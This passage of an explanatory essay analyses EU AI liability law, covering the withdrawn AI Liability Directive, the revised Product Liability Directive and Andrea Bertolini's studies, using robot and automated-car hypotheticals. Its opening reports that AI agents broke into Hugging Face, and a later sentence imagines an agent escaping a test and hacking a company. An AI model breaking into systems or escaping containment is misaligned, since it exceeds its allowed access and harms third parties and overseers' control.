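By then both sides could cite new examples involving AI agents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the proposal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

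Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. She argued that Europe could not shape global rules while its developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

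The AI Act is a weak answer to the complaint about compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, pointed out that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim anything. Van Sparrentak's charger example is also an imperfect argument for the withdrawn directive, because the rule she described is product liability, which the EU already has and has extended to software. The case for new rules is stronger for harm that product liability doesn't cover.

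Harm caused during testing is one example. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment. The Product Liability Directive does not make manufacturers liable for products they have not yet put on the market or into service, and it compensates only individuals. A European company hacked by an agent that escaped from a test would therefore have to sue under national law. The 2022 proposal could have helped the company prove causation, but only after the company had shown that the developer was at fault.

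The debate did not split strictly along party lines either. Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's 2020 work on strict liability and belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

### What applies instead

Without the directive, most claims against companies that use AI depend on national fault-based liability, together with any presumptions and strict liability rules each country already has. Claims against manufacturers can also use the Product Liability Directive. Its revised version covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

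Under the revised directive, the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. A robot that drives straight into a pushchair might meet the last condition.

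If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases, it can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if proving them is excessively difficult despite disclosure and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
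|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anyone at fault, including deployers | Manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain |
| Basis of liability | Fault | Defect, regardless of fault |
| Disclosure of evidence | High-risk AI systems only | All products |
| What the court may presume | Breach of a duty; link from fault to output | Defect; link from defect to damage |
| Who is compensated | Individuals and businesses | Individuals only |
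| What harm counts | Whatever national law covers | Death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work |

EU law therefore already combines strict liability with rebuttable presumptions. Victims who do not have to prove fault must still prove technical facts, and presumptions can help with those. The Parliament could have added similar disclosure rules and a presumption of causation to the strict liability for operators in its 2020 draft.

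The revised directive fills only part of the gap left by the withdrawal. If the robot was sound and the contractor ignored its instructions, the family has no claim against the manufacturer and must prove the contractor's fault under national law. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of her ethnicity usually cannot claim under the directive either, because it does not cover discrimination alone. The directive also does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. It allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

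Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised rules into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer, although they may be able to claim compensation from the state. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products put on the market before the deadline. If the city's robot went on sale in November 2026 and hits a pushchair in 2030, the family will have to prove the defect without the new disclosure rules and presumptions, unless national law provides its own.

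## Bertolini's studies and the dispute over deterrence and compensation

Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar in Italy, has written two studies on AI liability for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. He finished one in July 2020, three months before the Parliament voted for strict liability, and the other in July 2025, five months after the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. In both, he argues for strict liability mainly as a way to compensate victims, because he doubts that liability rules do much to prevent accidents.

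### One party to sue

Bertolini (2020) proposes a Risk-Management Approach, in which the law makes one party pay regardless of fault. That party should be whoever is best placed to identify a risk, minimize it and spread the cost of any remaining accidents, for example through insurance or a compensation fund. The victim sues only that party, which can then recover money from others through contracts or recourse. EU consumer law already works in a similar way, since a customer who buys faulty goods can claim from the shop even though the shop did not make them.

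In 2020 Bertolini opposed a single liability rule for all AI because the party best placed to pay compensation differs from one technology to another. He also opposed sorting AI systems by risk, because nobody had the data to measure how often they would cause harm or how severe it would be. He pointed out that an AI system for medical diagnosis is not necessarily less dangerous than a driverless car. He examined four technologies separately.

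| Technology | Bertolini's conclusion in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Existing law works well, and victims can easily see whom to sue |
| Connected and automated vehicles | The EU should simplify the rules, because too many parties may be liable |
| Medical robots and AI diagnosis | The law should protect doctors from excessive litigation and compensate patients in other ways, such as making the organisation liable |
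| Drones | Existing rules are adequate, but the EU could align them and focus on the operator |

These results give only limited support to strict liability for everything that lawmakers label high-risk. Bertolini concluded that the liability rules for industrial robots and drones needed little change, and that doctors should face less liability. For services with many contributors, such as AI trading on capital markets, he suggested a legal entity that victims could sue and whose members would share the losses according to their stakes. This is a modest version of the electronic personhood that the Parliament suggested in 2017.

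By 2025 the AI Act had sorted AI systems by risk. Bertolini still thought separate rules for each technology would be more precise, but he accepted the Act's high-risk category as a practical boundary for a liability rule.

### A car leaves the road

Bertolini tests the Commission's proposal against a case in which a partly automated car leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked car. A component may have failed, the driver may have switched the automation off and steered badly, or the driver may have left it on and ignored a warning to take over.

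To compare the Commission's text with the Parliament's, suppose a delivery company owns the car and one of its employees was driving. The car counts as high-risk under the AI Act and is on the Parliament's list.

Under the Commission's text, the owner of the parked car has to show, among other things, that the AI system's output caused the damage. Bertolini sees two ways to read this requirement. If "AI system" means the whole car, the owner can prove this easily, because the car plainly hit the parked one. If courts look at the whole chain of events instead, the owner must show that the driving system, not the driver, caused the car to leave the road.

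Bertolini argues that the stricter reading makes the presumption of causality circular. The presumption is supposed to spare victims the hardest part of proving causation, but to use it, they must first separate the human's part in the accident from the machine's, which may be the hardest part. The generous reading avoids this problem, but he objects that companies would then pay for accidents that happened while someone was using AI, whether or not AI caused them.

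The charge is convincing for machines that share control with a person, but much weaker for the street-cleaning robot, because nobody was steering it and the family could easily show that it hit the pushchair. In the car case, a log of who was steering would settle much of the question, but not whether a driver who ignored a warning could still have braked in time.

Bertolini also reads the Commission's proposal too narrowly in places. He argues that victims could use the presumption only if the defendant had breached a duty specific to AI, but the proposal also recognised other duties in EU and national law. His second example, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis, is weaker than the car example because the proposal excluded cases in which AI only gives advice and a human acts on it.

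The European Parliament's draft regulation has a similar problem. Article 4 makes the operator liable for harm caused by an activity, device or process "driven by that AI-system". If the software was steering, the delivery company is liable, however careful it was. If the employee was steering, the company can argue that the AI system was not driving anything. Recital 7 helps the company, because it says the mere operation of an autonomous system should not be enough for a claim.

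| What happened | Commission's proposal | Parliament's draft regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudged the bend and nobody was careless | No claim against the company, because there was no fault | The company pays |
| The software was steering and the driver ignored a warning | The owner must establish fault, and the presumption may then help with causation | The company pays |
| The driver had switched the software off | Ordinary negligence claim | Probably an ordinary negligence claim |
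| Nobody can tell who was steering | No presumption on the stricter reading | No strict liability on the stricter reading |

The Parliament's draft helps the victim far more than the Commission's when the software was clearly in control, but it may help no more when nobody can tell whether it was. Motor vehicle laws that impose strict liability for the operation of a car avoid this problem because they apply regardless of who or what was steering. In countries with such laws, the owner of the parked car would probably rely on them instead of either AI text.

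### Does one payer solve the problem?

Bertolini's main objection to the Parliament's draft is that it allows a system to have several operators. In the car case, these might include the delivery company, the mechanic and the firms that supply the network connection or the smart road. The draft makes operators jointly and severally liable, but Bertolini thinks this helps victims little when the cause is unknown. He reads the draft as making an operator liable only if the risk it controlled led to the accident. The victim might then have to sue all the operators to be sure of including the one that is liable.

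He compares this with a textbook case in which two hunters fire at the same moment and one of them hits a third, but nobody knows whose shot it was. Both did the same dangerous thing, so it seems fair to make both liable. He argues that an accident involving AI is more like a case where nobody knows whether the victim was shot, attacked by a wolf or hit by a falling branch.

The draft's wording mostly supports the opposite reading, under which the victim could sue any of the operators. Article 4 makes the operator liable for any harm its system causes, and each operator's degree of control matters only when they divide the damages among themselves afterwards. Bertolini also objects, fairly, that each operator would then have to insure against the whole loss, so several companies would pay premiums for the same accident.

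Bertolini would make a single operator liable, the last business in contact with the victim that used the AI system to provide a product or service. In the car case, this is the delivery company. The victim would know whom to sue, but might still have to argue about whether strict liability applied, because his preferred rule keeps the Parliament's "driven by" wording. The company could say that its employee was steering. The law could rule out that argument only by making the company pay for every accident that happens while the car is in use, which is close to the result he criticised in the generous reading of the Commission's text.

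Bertolini does not always propose a single payer either. To fit the AI Act, he would prefer to make both providers and deployers strictly liable, each for its own activities. He expects it to be obvious which of them should pay. The provider would pay if the victim was using a product or service offered under the provider's name, and the deployer would pay if another business was using the system.

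This works for the delivery company, which is a deployer. If the driver were instead a private individual on holiday, neither test would identify a payer, because the AI Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI privately, and the owner of the parked car was not using anybody's product. For a passenger in a robotaxi that carries the brands of both its developer and a taxi firm, the tests might identify two payers.

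An order of priority would fix this, with the deployer paying if there is one and the provider otherwise. Bertolini instead suggests lawmakers could consider joint and several liability for extra protection, although he had criticised the same arrangement in the Parliament's draft.

### The four options

Bertolini also objects to the Parliament's rule that presumes the operator is at fault when an AI system not on its high-risk list causes harm. The definition of AI is broad enough to cover a smart toothbrush, so he fears the rule would gradually replace much of national tort law. He would leave these systems to national law. He opposes the Parliament's caps as well, because EUR 2 million may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car that injures several people.

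In 2025 Bertolini compared four options for the EU. "High-risk" here has the meaning it has in the AI Act.

| His ranking | Option | Effect he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Strict liability for high-risk systems | Quick compensation, little litigation and the same rule across the EU |
| Second | A dedicated fault-based rule for high-risk systems, with a presumption of fault | Clearer duties and better protection, but more litigation than under strict liability |
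| Third | Withdraw the directive | National laws drift apart |
| Worst | Adopt the directive unchanged | National laws still drift apart, and better EU rules become harder to pass |

The second-best option uses the presumption of fault from Article 8 of the Parliament's draft. Bertolini expects it to work almost as well as strict liability. That seems optimistic, because if the software misjudged the bend and the delivery company could prove it had met all its duties, the owner of the parked car would get nothing from the company.

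The Commission chose the option Bertolini ranked third. Germany had already passed its own law on autonomous driving in 2021, an example of the fragmentation he expected.

Bertolini's case for ranking the unchanged directive last is less persuasive. He argues that even a weak EU law would discourage lawmakers from trying again. The Product Liability Directive gives him some support, because it went 39 years without a major revision. But the Commission's proposal included a review after five years that would have considered strict liability, while withdrawing the proposal left no date for returning to the question.

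In September 2024, the Parliament's research service had recommended adding strict liability to the directive, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The directive would also have covered general-purpose AI, which people can use for many different tasks, and the uses that the AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk. Like the Parliament's 2020 draft, it would have combined strict and fault-based liability in one law. Courts would then have had to decide which rule applied to which system, and Bertolini wants to avoid that uncertainty.

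### Does liability make products safer?

Bertolini concedes that, in theory, fault-based liability deters carelessness better than strict liability because a careful defendant pays nothing. He need not concede this much, since strict liability encourages care just as well in Shavell's model. Fault-based liability can still deter carelessness better where many victims fail to recover their losses.

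Bertolini believes that product liability has little effect on safety in practice. He finds no evidence that it leads companies to invest more in safety, and argues that regulation and reputation matter more. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within a short time, Boeing's share price fell long before a court could have penalized the company. But Boeing is a famous manufacturer and the crashes were fatal. Reputation may be a weaker deterrent for a small contractor whose robot bruises a child, because the injury may never make the news.

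He also cites a study of small aircraft in the United States, where lawsuits had threatened the industry's survival. In 1994, Congress passed a law that generally shields manufacturers from claims once an aircraft is more than 18 years old. By Bertolini's account, the number of accidents was unchanged 20 years later. However, manufacturers could still be sued over newer aircraft, so they had to design them with lawsuits in mind.

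Bertolini's third piece of evidence is litigation rates. American courts receive tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, whereas 25 EU countries together had 798 between 2000 and 2016. Product safety clearly doesn't differ nearly that much between the two markets, so he concludes that litigation and safety are unrelated. But many companies sell the same products in both markets. If they make a product safer because they fear American lawsuits, Europeans benefit without having to sue.

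All of this evidence concerns manufacturers, many of which must also comply with strict safety regulation. It does not show how operators of AI systems would respond to strict liability, including whether they would use risky machines less.

Bertolini's work on automated driving suggests that liability can influence design. In a 2020 article, he and Riccaboni argued that making manufacturers pay for every accident could lead to driverless cars without steering wheels, while making owners pay could lead to a different design. A manufacturer that has to pay for drivers' mistakes has a reason to remove the driver. If liability can influence whether a car has a steering wheel, it can probably also influence how safe the car is.

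Marchisio shares Bertolini's scepticism in *In support of “no-fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (2021). He considers it inappropriate to rely on liability to encourage safety in the market for AI devices, and supports no-fault rules instead.

### Do victims get compensation?

Bertolini's evidence on compensation comes mainly from a 2018 evaluation of the Product Liability Directive for the Commission. The evaluation covered 798 cases, or about 50 a year across 25 countries. When courts applied the directive, claimants won no more than 60 percent of cases, mainly because they struggled to prove the defect and the causal link. In a fifth of judgments about defective products, courts relied on other rules, such as contract law.

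A success rate of up to 60 percent is not obviously bad, but the small number of cases is more worrying because it suggests that people with modest losses do not sue. Bertolini notes that the cases cluster around simple products, serious harm such as injuries from medicines, and claimants such as businesses that can afford a difficult lawsuit. The owner of a dented car would rarely pay an expert to analyse driving software. However, court statistics leave out settlements and insurance payments, so they show that people seldom use the directive but do not show how many victims go without compensation.

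The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. In a 2016 Italian case that Bertolini describes, a camper van worth over EUR 70,000 caught fire, and the court ruled that the owner could claim only for the belongings inside. Bertolini would let victims recover for damage to the product too, because an automated car may be the most valuable thing damaged in its own accident.

The directive never required victims to prove fault, so these figures suggest that strict liability does not help much if victims still have to prove a defect. That supports Bertolini's case for operator liability, which would not require that proof, but it also supports the presumptions of defect and causation in the revised Product Liability Directive. Bertolini doubts that the presumptions will work consistently, because judges have to interpret vague conditions such as excessive difficulty. He also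 warns that manufacturers could respond to disclosure orders by overwhelming claimants with documents. There is no evidence yet either way, because the revised rules are only just taking effect.

### Innovation and small firms

The European Parliament's resolution asked lawmakers to examine how new liability rules would affect small firms before going further. Bertolini expects strict liability to help innovation because companies could predict their costs, insure against them and pass the premiums on to customers. Customers would also be more willing to try a new technology if they knew that someone would pay for accidents.

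He acknowledges that companies can pass on the full cost only if customers are not very sensitive to price. Recourse may also favour larger firms, because a company that has paid for many similar accidents can combine them into one claim against the manufacturer, which a contractor with a single accident cannot do.

The European Parliament (2020) tried to quantify the benefits of common EU rules in an assessment published alongside its work on the draft regulation. It based the calculation on two earlier studies that covered only certain sectors, such as autonomous vehicles, and mainly considered effects on research and development. The Parliament therefore called its figures preliminary. The figures also help little in choosing between strict liability and presumptions, since either could bring some of the benefits of a common rule.

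Bertolini admits that the AI Act's categories do not rest on any measurement of risk. Two industrial robots might use AI to avoid obstacles in similar surroundings, but the Act might class only one as high-risk because their makers have to certify them differently. Under his preferred rule, only the operator of the high-risk robot would be strictly liable. He wants a procedure that certifies a system's category in advance, so that companies do not have to wait for a judge to decide. He also notes that an explicit list like the one the Parliament planned could have given companies more certainty.

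Even with a clear category, strict liability that applied only to AI could discourage safer technology. Suppose a van with a human driver causes EUR 1,000 of harm a year, but its victims have to prove fault and recover only EUR 300. An automated van causes EUR 600 of harm, and strict liability makes its operator pay for all of it. The operator of the safer van then pays twice as much. If the two vans compete for the same customers, that operator cannot easily raise prices to cover the difference. Strict liability for both vans would remove this disadvantage, and some countries' motor vehicle laws already impose it.
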